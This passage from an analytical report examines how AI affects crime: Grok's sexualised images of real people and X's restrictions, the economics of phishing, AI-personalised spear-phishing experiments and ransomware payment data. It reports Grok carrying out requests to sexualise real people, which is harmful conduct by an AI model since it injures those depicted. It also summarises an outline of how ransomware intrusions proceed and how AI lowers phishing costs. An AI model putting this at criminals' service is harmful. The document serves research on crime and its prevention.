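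Cui and colleagues also report that 55.8% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of the increase is due to where researchers looked, because MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets. But the technology must also have contributed, since newer tools need only one good photograph, which almost everyone has online, while older tools needed dozens, which few private individuals have.

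The obstacles that limit other crimes were mostly absent. The offender wants the image itself, so he doesn't need to find a buyer. He doesn't need to search for a victim either. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" undressed. The risk must also have seemed slight, since thousands of people made their requests in public, and they had some reason to think so. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity, but it had promptly removed those reported as copyright breaches.

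Far fewer of these people would have used a tool that they had to adapt first. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of hacking forums, uses Grok as its example of a model that enables harm "out of the box", without specialist work.

### The Grok restrictions as a test of friction

On January 8 and 9, 2026, X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it announced technical blocks on editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. After the second change, Grok did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

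A subscription is a small obstacle to anyone determined to make these images, so the quick fall in output suggests that many users were *marginal offenders*, who took part because it was free and immediate. Paying also links an account to a bank card, so the paywall may have raised the perceived risk as well as the cost. But the craze might have faded anyway, and the investigations that several governments had begun may have deterred users. No published data separate these explanations.

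The abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues sampled about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after both restrictions. In 1,526 (3.05%) of the 50,041 conversations with images they could analyse, Grok carried out an explicit request to sexualise a real person. The rate was 2.94% excluding users who presented themselves as the person in the picture. Comparing these rates with the 41% or 65% of early January wouldn't show that the restrictions worked, because the January figures include any sexualised picture, whatever the user had asked for. Nobody has applied the stricter definition to that period, so the study can't establish whether the rate rose or fell.

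The 1,526 cases came from 839 users who were still making such requests. The 170 who had made more than one accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth. One would expect this concentration if friction had driven off casual users and left the committed ones, although requests may have been similarly concentrated in January.

Some users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions did not cover. Futurism cites reporting by Wired that the web version still made graphic images for free after the paywall. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* refers to reports that the app could still undress people after 14 January. It is unknown how much of the fall on X was displacement to the app and website.

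An earlier disruption is a better test of displacement. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepFakes closed after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites. They predicted how much would have been posted in each site's deepfake section without these events, using a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other pornographic sections that had followed the same path before the vote. Actual posts exceeded the prediction by about 3,300 a week on 4chan, 740 on the second site and 100 in the AI section of the third. They conclude that the activity moved elsewhere rather than shrinking.

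That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The increase on the second site began weeks before the vote, and 4chan was recovering from an 11-day outage. AI tools also kept improving during 2025, which would have raised activity in the deepfake sections but not the others, the same pattern displacement would produce. The law had hardly been tested as a deterrent, since the study found no sign that any of the three sites was taking material down.

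People who post on such sites are more committed than those who joined in on X because everyone else was doing it. Professional car thieves in the Netherlands found ways round the immobiliser while joyriders mostly gave up, and committed and casual deepfake users seem likely to split the same way.

### Images, harm and replacement

Images are much easier to count than harm. Users made many pictures of the same people, so the 1.8 million pictures do not represent 1.8 million victims. A bikini edit of a film star probably does less damage than an explicit video of a classmate that circulates around a school. In the expected-harm formula, the number of attempts per person, *a*, can rise sharply while the average damage, *D*, falls. Nobody has measured *D* for these images, so a fourteenfold rise in output doesn't show that harm rose fourteenfold. For child abuse material, though, there is little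 sign that AI output is milder. IWF placed 65% of the AI videos it found in 2025 in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

Some AI fakes also replace older kinds of abuse, such as the Photoshop work that 4chan users once requested. But the older production was too small for replacement to explain much of what happened on X. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Videos took more work than single images, but Grok still produced far more in nine days than that entire collection.

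British children's reports also suggest that sexual deepfakes are adding to older forms of abuse. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* records 1,894 submissions to Report Remove, at least 50% more than in 2024, when the total was therefore below 1,300. About 1,500 of the 2025 submissions did not involve suspected fakes (397 did), so reports of genuine images seem to have risen too. According to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, reports of sexual blackmail had passed their 2025 total by the middle of 2026, and 95% involved boys, whereas nearly all the AI-made images show girls. Greater awareness of the service could have raised every category, but if fakes were mainly replacing older abuse, some of these numbers should have fallen.

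## Phishing and fraud: which victims are worth attacking

Unlike most makers of sexual deepfakes, fraudsters want money, and fooling someone is only one step towards getting it. Phishing means sending messages that impersonate a trusted person or company, so that the recipient clicks a link, gives up a password or makes a payment. Language models help fraudsters by writing fluent, convincing messages, but better messages lead to more theft only if there are more people worth sending them to.

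*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, asks why attackers had so few victims when most of the world's roughly two billion internet users ignored most security advice. In one survey the paper cites, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year, far fewer than would be expected if attackers exploited every weakness.

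### An attack has to pay on average

Criminals who want money usually send the same attack to thousands or millions of strangers, since reaching a million people costs little more than reaching a thousand. Security specialists often imagine instead a single attacker who tries everything against a single defender, so that the defender is only as safe as her weakest point. Florêncio and Herley argue that this can't be everyone's situation, because there are far too few attackers to study each user individually.

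These attackers don't know in advance who will fall for the trick or who has anything worth taking. They pay to attack everyone and collect only from a few. In slightly simplified form, their expected profit is

*profit* = (1 − *b*) × (sum over all targets of *chance of success* × *gain*) − *cost of reaching all of them*

where *b* is the chance that a bank or another company blocks the fraud. An attack that is certain to work on one particular person can still lose money overall. In that case criminals don't bother with it, and that person goes unharmed.

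The paper's example is a woman with $100 in a bank account and her dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, a script can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people targeted. Anyone else who tried the attack on the same people would get into the same account, so 100 criminals with the same idea would have to split the $100, and each would make about a dollar from targeting a million people.

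Careless people are protected by other people's caution and by the variety of ways in which people are careless. If everyone had a different bad habit, no single attack would catch enough people to be profitable. But this protection depends on the expense of studying people one at a time. Language models can reduce that expense, so they could expose people who had been safe only because looking for their particular weakness wasn't profitable.

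The model applies only to attackers who want money and don't know their victims. It leaves out revenge, curiosity and espionage. A jealous man, for example, can use what he knows about his ex-wife, such as her dog's name, and doesn't need the attack to work on anyone else.

### Why an implausible story can be profitable

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applied similar accounting to emails that promise a share of a secret fortune. The sender later asks for money to release it. On a website that collects these emails, 51% of them mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. This seems a strange choice, because many people associate Nigeria with this scam.

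Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but once someone replies, the scammer has to keep up a correspondence and sometimes telephone. Someone who asks questions for two weeks and then backs out has used up that labour and paid nothing. Herley calls such people false positives.

A more plausible scam email would attract more replies from people who would eventually pay, but also far more from people who wouldn't. Anyone who has seen the scam before, searches for it online or asks a sensible relative will ignore an absurd email. The few people who still reply are unusually likely to pay, so the absurd story saves the scammer from working on people who won't.

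Herley derived this explanation from a model, without testing different emails or interviewing scammers, who may simply copy one another. Even if they do, the model shows that a message that draws more responses can make less money.

### How many viable victims a fraud needs

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for when a group of people is worth attacking. Suppose a fraudster spends *c* on each target, a share *d* of the targets will pay, and each of those yields *g*. A "target" here is anyone on whom the fraudster spends effort, such as a person who has answered the first email. The average income per target is *d* × *g*, so the fraud makes a profit if *dg* > *c*, or

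*d* > *c* / *g*

An attack is profitable only if the share of viable victims among the targets exceeds the cost per target divided by the gain per victim. Herley writes this threshold as *C*/(*G* + *C*), which is equivalent because *G* is the gain minus the cost of the attack. This is also the offender's decision inequality for a large number of targets, leaving out punishment and other uses of the fraudster's time.

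If each victim yields $2,000 and each target costs $20 to attack, more than 1% of the targets must be viable for the attack to be profitable. If an AI system takes over most of the correspondence and cuts the cost per target to $2, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The table applies these figures to three hypothetical groups of 10,000 people.

| Share who would pay | Victims if attacked | Profit at $20 per target | Profit at $2 per target |
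|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | $400,000 | $580,000 |
| 0.5% | 50 | −$100,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.05% | 5 | −$190,000 | −$10,000 |

At $20 the fraudster attacks only the first group, and at $2 the second also becomes profitable. The 50 new victims would always have paid, but they were safe because finding them meant wasting effort on 9,950 others. The five viable people in the third group are still safe.

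In this example, a tenfold fall in cost doubles the number of people attacked but raises the number of victims by only a sixth, from 300 to 350. If the middle group had 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the number of victims would rise to 800. The effect of cheaper attacks therefore depends on how many people lie between the old threshold and the new one.

Cheaper attacks also make smaller sums worth stealing. If 1% of targets would pay, an attacker who spends $20 per target must take more than $2,000 from each victim to profit, but one who spends $2 per target needs only more than $200. People with modest savings could become worthwhile targets even if they are no more gullible than before.

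Fraudsters earn more by choosing targets than by attacking a whole group if they can tell who is likely to pay. Herley models this with a score that ranks people imperfectly. In one example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of the population is viable, meaning they would pay if attacked, the most profitable strategy reaches about 82% of the viable people. If only 1% is viable, it reaches 34% of them, so a tenfold fall in the number of viable people cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. Improving the score normally takes many examples of past victims, which are scarce when viable people are rare. A language model that reads someone's public web pages might supply some of the missing information, though those pages seldom show how gullible the person is.

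The cost per target also affects who can afford to start. Herley considers a fraudster with $10,000 who spends $20 on each target and finds one victim in a thousand. The chance of running out of money before the first success is about 60%. At $2 per target, the same budget covers 5,000 attempts and the chance falls below 1%. AI could therefore bring in people who could not have afforded the early losses. But they would compete for many of the same victims, so the number of fraudsters could rise faster than the amount they steal.

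### Experiments with AI-written spear phishing

Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. A later article by Herley, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, lists it among the attacks that criminals can't expand without much more work, because every target requires research. Experiments have since tested whether language models can do that research and write the messages.

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes an early experiment in which Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 112 people. Of those who received emails written by GPT-4, 37% clicked the link, compared with 74% of those who received emails that experts wrote by hand using a method based on psychological biases.

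In the next experiment, the AI emails did about as well as those written by human experts. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, tested phishing emails on 101 participants, using a tool that collects public information about each person and writes a personalised email. Control emails had a click rate of 12%, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with a human in the loop. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had only about 25 people. The advantage over the control emails is too large to be chance, but the AI's true click rate could be 20 percentage points above or below the experts'.

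*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 7,741 recipients, run as part of a university's security training. The system started with only an email address, searched the web, and extracted what seemed to concern that person from the first five results. It then wrote a profile and an email based on it. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether people or models wrote them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for those personalised by hand.

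The two experiments gave different results on whether AI matches a skilled person. The larger one gives more precise estimates, but it used models that an attacker could run on their own machines, with little tuning. Czybik and colleagues regard its result as a lower bound. Models have improved since, so the gap is probably narrower now. Click rates for AI-written emails also differed so much between the experiments (54% against 10%) that neither is a good estimate for the general public.

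Cost matters more for the threshold than the click rate does. Czybik and colleagues put it at about three cents per email, although their budget of $150 for the 3,310 people with public information implies nearer five. If a tenth of recipients click, that is less than 50 cents per click. A person earning $15 an hour who spent 20 minutes on each email would cost $5 per email, or about $21 per click at the 24.2% rate. Human effort got more clicks per email, but the AI would be far cheaper per click. Personalisation no longer seems to need much labour for each target, which undermines Herley's reason for classing spear phishing as an attack that doesn't scale.

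An earlier version of Heiding's study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for larger audiences. This estimate comes from an economic analysis, not from criminals' earnings. A large ratio can also result from a very small starting profit. In the $2,000 example, a group of 10,000 people with 105 viable victims brings in $210,000. If attacking each target costs $20, the profit is $10,000. If it costs $2, the profit is $190,000, which is 19 times as much from the same victims, though such a rise would certainly attract more fraudsters.

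### From a click to stolen money

Both sets of experiments measure clicks. To make money, a phisher still needs the person to type in a password, the password to work, the account to contain money and the money to reach somewhere the bank can't recover it. People who click on a convincing email may also be more likely to have second thoughts later than people who respond to an obvious fake. If so, the extra clicks from a convincing email are worth less on average than the clicks a cruder one would have got.

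Moving the stolen money may be the hardest part of the fraud. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, infer this from American banking rules. A federal regulation limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, customers could send their own savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to offer these refunds if that were easy, so moving money irreversibly and without trace must be hard.

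Thieves get round the problem with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing it is a work-from-home job. In the paper's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. The bank then discovers the fraud, refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up losing the $8,100 that the thief gained. Because most mules handle only one transfer before their accounts become useless, the thief needs a constant supply of new ones.

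Stolen passwords were far more plentiful than mules. Researchers who examined one network of infected computers found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Florêncio and Herley also cite an estimate by the network company Cisco that there could be up to 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle. Even when a transfer went through, banks often reversed it. In five thefts from American organisations that the paper lists, banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million. A journalist chose which cases to report, so they may not be typical.

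The low prices of stolen credentials also suggest that emptying an account is hard. One study found sellers asking $500 for credentials to accounts with a face value of $10 million. If emptying an account were simple, the sellers would presumably do it themselves. But these prices are weaker evidence than they seem. Florêncio and Herley themselves say that nobody had documented a completed sale in these markets and that cheating was common, so prices may be low partly because many of the credentials were fake or no longer worked.

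If mules are the binding constraint, better phishing emails will raise the number of stolen passwords much more than the amount of stolen money. A thief who can cash out ten accounts a month can still cash out only ten after AI raises the supply of passwords from 40 to 100. The thief could choose the ten richest accounts, so losses might rise somewhat, but not in proportion to the number of passwords. AI might also help recruit mules, since recruitment relies on persuasive messages too, but none of the phishing experiments tested that.

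### Losses reported to the FBI

The best-known American figures come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
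| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| AI-related (overlaps with the others) | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Phishing produced more complaints than any other crime type but only about 1% of the losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment, produced an eighth as many complaints as phishing but 14 times the losses. The phishing figure probably understates the losses that phishing leads to, since a large fraud that began with a phishing email may be recorded under another heading. Even so, the number of phishing messages is a poor guide to how much money is lost.

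These figures also show that the password-stealing argument is partly out of date. In investment fraud and business email compromise, the victim usually sends the money, so the thief doesn't need to break into an account and guarantees against unauthorised transfers may not apply. Complaints involving cryptocurrency, which is generally much harder to recover than a bank transfer, accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses. But some large frauds still rely on intermediaries. Scams in which couriers collect gold from victims led to about 725 complaints and $312 million in losses.

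For cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion, labour may be a more important limit than cashing out. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, forcing trafficked people to win victims' trust over a long period. An AI system that could hold those conversations would lower the cost per target in the most lucrative kind of fraud in the table. The gangs would save less than an employer paying normal wages, because forced labour is already cheap.

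The AI-related category, new in the 2025 report, is a label attached to complaints of any type. It covers about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams account for $632 million of the category's $893 million in losses, which probably explains why its average loss is so high. The high average doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more costly to the victim.

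The FBI acknowledges that the category may understate AI's role, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. But the category may also include frauds that would have happened without AI, so the $893 million could be higher or lower than the additional losses AI caused.

IC3 adds up the losses reported to it without scaling them up to the population, so one false claim distorts its totals much less than it would a survey-based estimate. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley show that one person who claims a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 people can add $10 billion to a national estimate. But IC3's totals leave out victims who don't complain, and they can rise when more people report, even if fraud hasn't increased.

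There is no earlier figure to compare the AI category with. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, so even if every dollar in the category were a new loss that year, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Reported losses have also grown more slowly since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years.

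## Ransomware: more victims, fewer payments

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files, making them unreadable without a key that the attacker offers to sell. Most gangs now copy the files first and threaten to publish them as well. Some skip the encryption and only demand money for not publishing the stolen data, which is called *data-theft extortion*.

A thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money past the bank. An extortionist doesn't, because the victim sends it, but the victim first has to agree. A gang's income is therefore

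*income* = *victims* × *payment rate* × *average payment*

where the *payment rate* is the share of extortion victims who pay. An AI system that makes computers easier to break into can raise the number of victims, but it will raise income only if enough of the additional victims pay.

### How an attack becomes a payment

LockBit was for several years the most active ransomware gang. In May 2025, somebody hacked its management panel and published the database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the leak to reconstruct the gang's business.

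Ransomware attackers log in with stolen passwords or exploit a flaw in equipment that faces the internet. They then gain administrator rights, disable security software and delete backups. They copy the data they want, encrypt the victim's files and leave a note with directions to a private chat. In the chat, the gang offers to decrypt a few test files to prove that its key works, and presses for a quick settlement. The victim pays in Bitcoin. In the payments that Castaño and colleagues traced, a small part went straight to addresses where it stayed for a long time, presumably the gang's own share. The rest passed through two very large addresses that appear to belong to cryptocurrency exchanges, probably on its way to whoever had carried out the attack.

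That person is usually an affiliate. The operators of a ransomware gang write the software and run the chat and the website where the gang publishes stolen data. Affiliates break into the victims' networks and keep most of the ransom. At Qilin, one of the largest gangs, they keep 80–85%, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). Affiliates can also buy access to networks that "initial access brokers" have already broken into.

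People who can't write ransomware have been able to rent it for years, so some of the *uplift* that an AI system could give a beginner was already for sale. LockBit's panel had 75 users, 62 of them labelled "newbie", and the gang ran a $777 entry-level scheme to find new affiliates.

### Why ransomware grew in the late 2010s

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that ransomware grew because criminals found better ways of doing business. The attacks largely used methods that malware aimed at bank customers had used for nearly a decade. Earlier attempts at computer extortion had made little money.

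Lyne and MacColl list six changes in ransomware. Gangs began targeting organisations instead of individuals, since organisations could afford larger ransoms. They ran each attack by hand and set the demand to suit the victim. Criminals specialised and bought services from one another, and some gangs organised themselves somewhat like companies. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect ransoms. Gangs also built brands, because victims need some reason to expect a working decryption key before paying.

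Cryptocurrency is also a technology, but it helped gangs collect money rather than break in. It also removed the need for money mules, who had limited how much password thieves could steal in the previous decade. The commentary doesn't measure how much each change contributed, and several happened at about the same time. But the attack methods were available years before the boom, so a lack of technique can't have been holding ransomware back.

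Lyne and MacColl conclude from this history that criminals innovate when they have to. A gang that makes good money from an old method gains little by experimenting with a new one.

### Cl0p's five mass thefts

The gang Cl0p has repeated one kind of attack often enough to show how a gang's income changes when it can easily get into many companies' systems. It buys a "zero-day" (a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about) in a product that many companies use to store or transfer files. It then copies data from as many of those companies as it can before anyone notices, and demands payment from each without encrypting anything.

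The estimates below come from *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) by Coveware, a company that advises extortion victims and negotiates for them. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Product attacked | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | 100 or more | about 25% | 25 or more |
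| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none among Coveware's cases | – |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | among the lowest of the five | – |

Between Cl0p's GoAnywhere and MOVEit thefts, the share of victims who paid fell to an eighth of its earlier level, but the number of victims rose about twentyfold, so the number who paid more than doubled. MOVEit may well have been Cl0p's most profitable theft, even though almost every victim refused to pay.

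A gang can tolerate a very low payment rate because its main expense comes before the first demand. Coveware mentions reports that the flaw used against Accellion cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If a similar flaw cost $300,000 and each paying victim sent $400,000, one payment would cover it, which is a payment rate of 0.04% among 2,500 victims. Greater scale can make up for a falling rate until the rate is close to zero, but it no longer did in the last two thefts, which had several hundred victims and hardly any payers.

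Coveware's figures cover only the cases it handled, and a zero can mislead when the sample size is unknown. If Coveware had advised 30 of the Cleo victims and 5% of all victims had paid, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of its clients paid. The MOVEit rate may also be low because the 2,000 to 3,000 organisations in the denominator include some that the theft affected only indirectly, for instance through a supplier, and they had less reason to negotiate. Lyne and MacColl add that Cl0p seems to have had trouble managing so many victims at once, so it may have neglected some who would have paid.

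Those explanations work less well for the Oracle campaign, which had far fewer victims. The circumstances also favoured the gang, because the data were often sensitive and victims generally couldn't tell what Cl0p had taken. Many MOVEit victims had been able to work that out, and the Cleo data had been fairly harmless. Coveware attributes the Oracle victims' refusals to what companies had learned about paying ransoms. Payment doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach or make lawsuits much less likely, and gangs often keep the data and return with another demand.

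The victim's decision can be written as an inequality like the offender's. Paying for silence makes sense only if

*R* < *L* × (*u* − *v*)

where *R* is the ransom, *L* is the loss if the data come out, *u* is the chance that they come out if the victim refuses and *v* is the chance that they come out anyway after payment. Suppose publication would cost a company $5 million and is 90% likely if it refuses. If payment cuts that chance to 40%, silence is worth up to $2.5 million. If payment cuts it only to 80%, silence is worth $500,000, and if payment changes nothing, silence is worth nothing however damaging the data are.

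Encryption lets the gang sell a decryption key, which is a better product. The victim can test the key on a few files before paying, and a company with no backups needs it. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encryption for this reason.

### Total payments and claimed victims

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the broadest estimate of what ransomware gangs earn. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) estimates that victims paid $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million of 2024, while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50%.

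The 8% fall probably reflects 2025 payments that haven't been identified yet. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million, almost exactly the revised 2024 total. Income per claimed victim would still have fallen by about a third, because the number of claimed victims rose by 50%.

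The growth in victims is also less certain than it looks. The count comes from websites where gangs name the victims they claim. Gangs sometimes invent victims or repost old ones, and almost all gangs offer to leave a victim off the site if it pays. A falling payment rate therefore makes the list longer even if the number of attacks stays the same. If a gang attacks 1,000 companies and 60% pay, it has 400 left to name. If only 30% pay, it has 700, an increase of 75%.

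The counts have kept rising in 2026. GuidePoint Security, a security company that also negotiates with gangs, counted 2,279 claimed victims in the second quarter, 43% more than a year earlier, and a record 91 active gangs. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another company, Check Point, counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter, which ended just as AI-assisted intrusions were beginning to rise. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) attributes less than half of that activity to the ten largest gangs.

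*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of Coveware's cases in the same quarter ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000 and the average just over $1 million. The payment rate was slightly above the previous quarter's record low, when only 15% of victims of pure data theft paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

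Income per attack can be high even when few victims pay. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, when 23% of victims paid an average of $377,000. That comes to about $87,000 per case, counting those who paid nothing. A year later slightly fewer paid, but the average payment was larger, which raised the figure to more than $200,000. A few very large settlements can change these averages considerably (the average had fallen by 45% since the previous quarter), so the increase may not last. Coveware's clients are also larger than most victims. Chainalysis, which also tracks small payments, found a median payment of only $59,556 in 2025, though that was more than four times the 2024 figure.

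Ransomware gangs' income is a poor measure of the harm they do, because victims who refuse to pay still suffer losses. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost the economy about £1.9 billion, more than twice the total payments Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs that year.

### Why surveys find that half of victims pay

Proofpoint, which sells email security, surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries in March and April 2026. Among organisations that ransomware had affected, 54% had paid (Proofpoint, 2026). Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, similarly found that 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid.

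The surveys and the caseworkers mostly measure different groups. Sophos calculates its 48% payment rate only from victims whose data was encrypted, and it reports that this happened in 56% of attacks. If no other victims paid, the rate across all attacked organisations would be 27% (48% of 56%), which is close to Coveware's figure. The true rate would be a little higher, since some victims pay only to keep stolen data private.

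| Source | Who is in the count | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | clients who sought its help | third quarter of 2026 | just over 20% |
| Chainalysis | traced payments against victims that gangs claimed | 2025 | 28% |
| Sophos | surveyed victims with encrypted data | 2026 survey | 48% |
| Proofpoint | surveyed organisations that ransomware affected | 2026 survey | 54% |

A company that hires Coveware gets experienced advice, much of it against paying, so Coveware's sample probably contains too few payers. The sample also misses companies that paid quietly on their own and companies that ignored the demand. Survey respondents are more likely to report an attack that stopped work for a week than a threatening email about stolen files, and the disruptive attacks are the ones that lead to payment. Some respondents won't know whether their employer paid.

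Proofpoint's national figures, such as its finding that 93% of affected American organisations had paid, are less reliable than its overall figure because they come from smaller samples. An even split would give each country about 80 respondents, and the payment rate includes only those whose organisations had suffered an attack.

Chainalysis's share has a different weakness, which is that it depends heavily on how many victims the gangs choose to name. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts it at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. With 50% more claimed victims and the same number of payers, the share would have fallen only to about 43% in 2025. Some 2025 payers are still missing from the data, and some victims may really have stopped paying.

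Sources also disagree about the direction of the trend. The consultancy S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, nearly half of them ransomware, and found that 24% of ransomware victims paid, up from 14% the year before, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*. That rise may reflect a change in who called S-RM for help. The 24% figure is still close to Coveware's, and most of the evidence fits a payment rate between a fifth and a third of attacked organisations.

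### What the LockBit takedown did

In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. Several governments also imposed sanctions on LockBit's administrators and affiliates. Its revenue fell almost 80% that year, according to Chainalysis figures that Castaño and colleagues cite.

Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) reports that the number of attacks held steady in 2024 while payments fell. In 2025, claimed victims rose by 58% and a record 124 gangs named at least one, according to GuidePoint Security's *2025 Shattered Records*. VPNCentral's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall* reports Google's finding that Qilin and Akira had filled the gap left by LockBit and three other weakened gangs.

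This is *displacement*, and the split between operators and affiliates makes it easy. A takedown removes a brand, a website and some software, but the affiliates keep their skills and their access to victims' networks, and rival gangs want them. After police disrupted the gang BlackCat in late 2023, it offered affiliates 90% of each ransom to stay. Displacement can also happen without arrests. RansomHub collapsed in 2025 after its administrators and affiliates fell out, and the affiliates went elsewhere.

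LockBit itself came back. At least seven users of the leaked panel appear, from their usernames, to have been affiliates before the takedown. The gang claimed 5% of victims in the second quarter of 2026. GuidePoint notes that sanctions still limit what LockBit can collect from American victims, who risk breaking the law if they pay.

The operation may have reduced payments more than attacks. Investigators found that LockBit had kept the stolen data of victims who had paid for its deletion. In the victim's inequality, this raises *v*, the chance that the data come out anyway, for every gang that demands payment to keep data secret. Payment also failed to protect several victims of the Silent Ransom Group, who had paid to stay anonymous but were identified in the group's leaked chats in 2026. The effect of these broken promises is hard to separate from that of better backups and stricter reporting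 rules, which were also reducing payments.

### Is access to victims the limit?

Lyne and MacColl think access to victims is "not a limiting factor" on ransomware. Security is so poor in so many organisations that the supply of victims is practically unlimited. AI tools that find software flaws, such as Anthropic's model Mythos, would therefore give gangs more of the access they already have in abundance.

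Prices give some support to the view that access to victims' networks is not the bottleneck. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the security company Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs collected. If access were the bottleneck, its sellers would probably receive a larger share. But the average includes a lot of cheap access, much of which Darkweb IQ describes as "operationally constrained". Access that gives control over a whole corporate network still sells at a premium.

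The gang Akira provides the best evidence on the other side. In 2024 its affiliates stole passwords through a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access equipment, and they kept using them well into 2025. GuidePoint identified 78 payments to Akira in the first half of 2025, worth more than $42 million. A year later, when Akira had no comparable flaw to exploit, GuidePoint identified 39 payments worth $8.7 million. GuidePoint concludes that access determines the volume of payments in the short term.

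Qilin, by contrast, collected less over the same period even though its claimed victims doubled, from 326 to 659. The number of payments fell from 65 to 43, and their total value fell from $26.8 million to $19.9 million. GuidePoint suspects that many of these attacks did too little damage to force payment, because victims now tend to pay only if the attackers have destroyed their backups.

Both records make sense if "access" covers two different things. Qilin gained little from having more ways into individual companies' networks, which are easy to get. Akira lost most of its income without a scarcer kind of access, a way into many networks where the attacker can then lock everything. AI tools that only find more ways in would mainly produce more victims like Qilin's. Tools that help an affiliate take over the whole network and reach the backups could raise payments as well.

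### JadePuffer: an AI agent without a business

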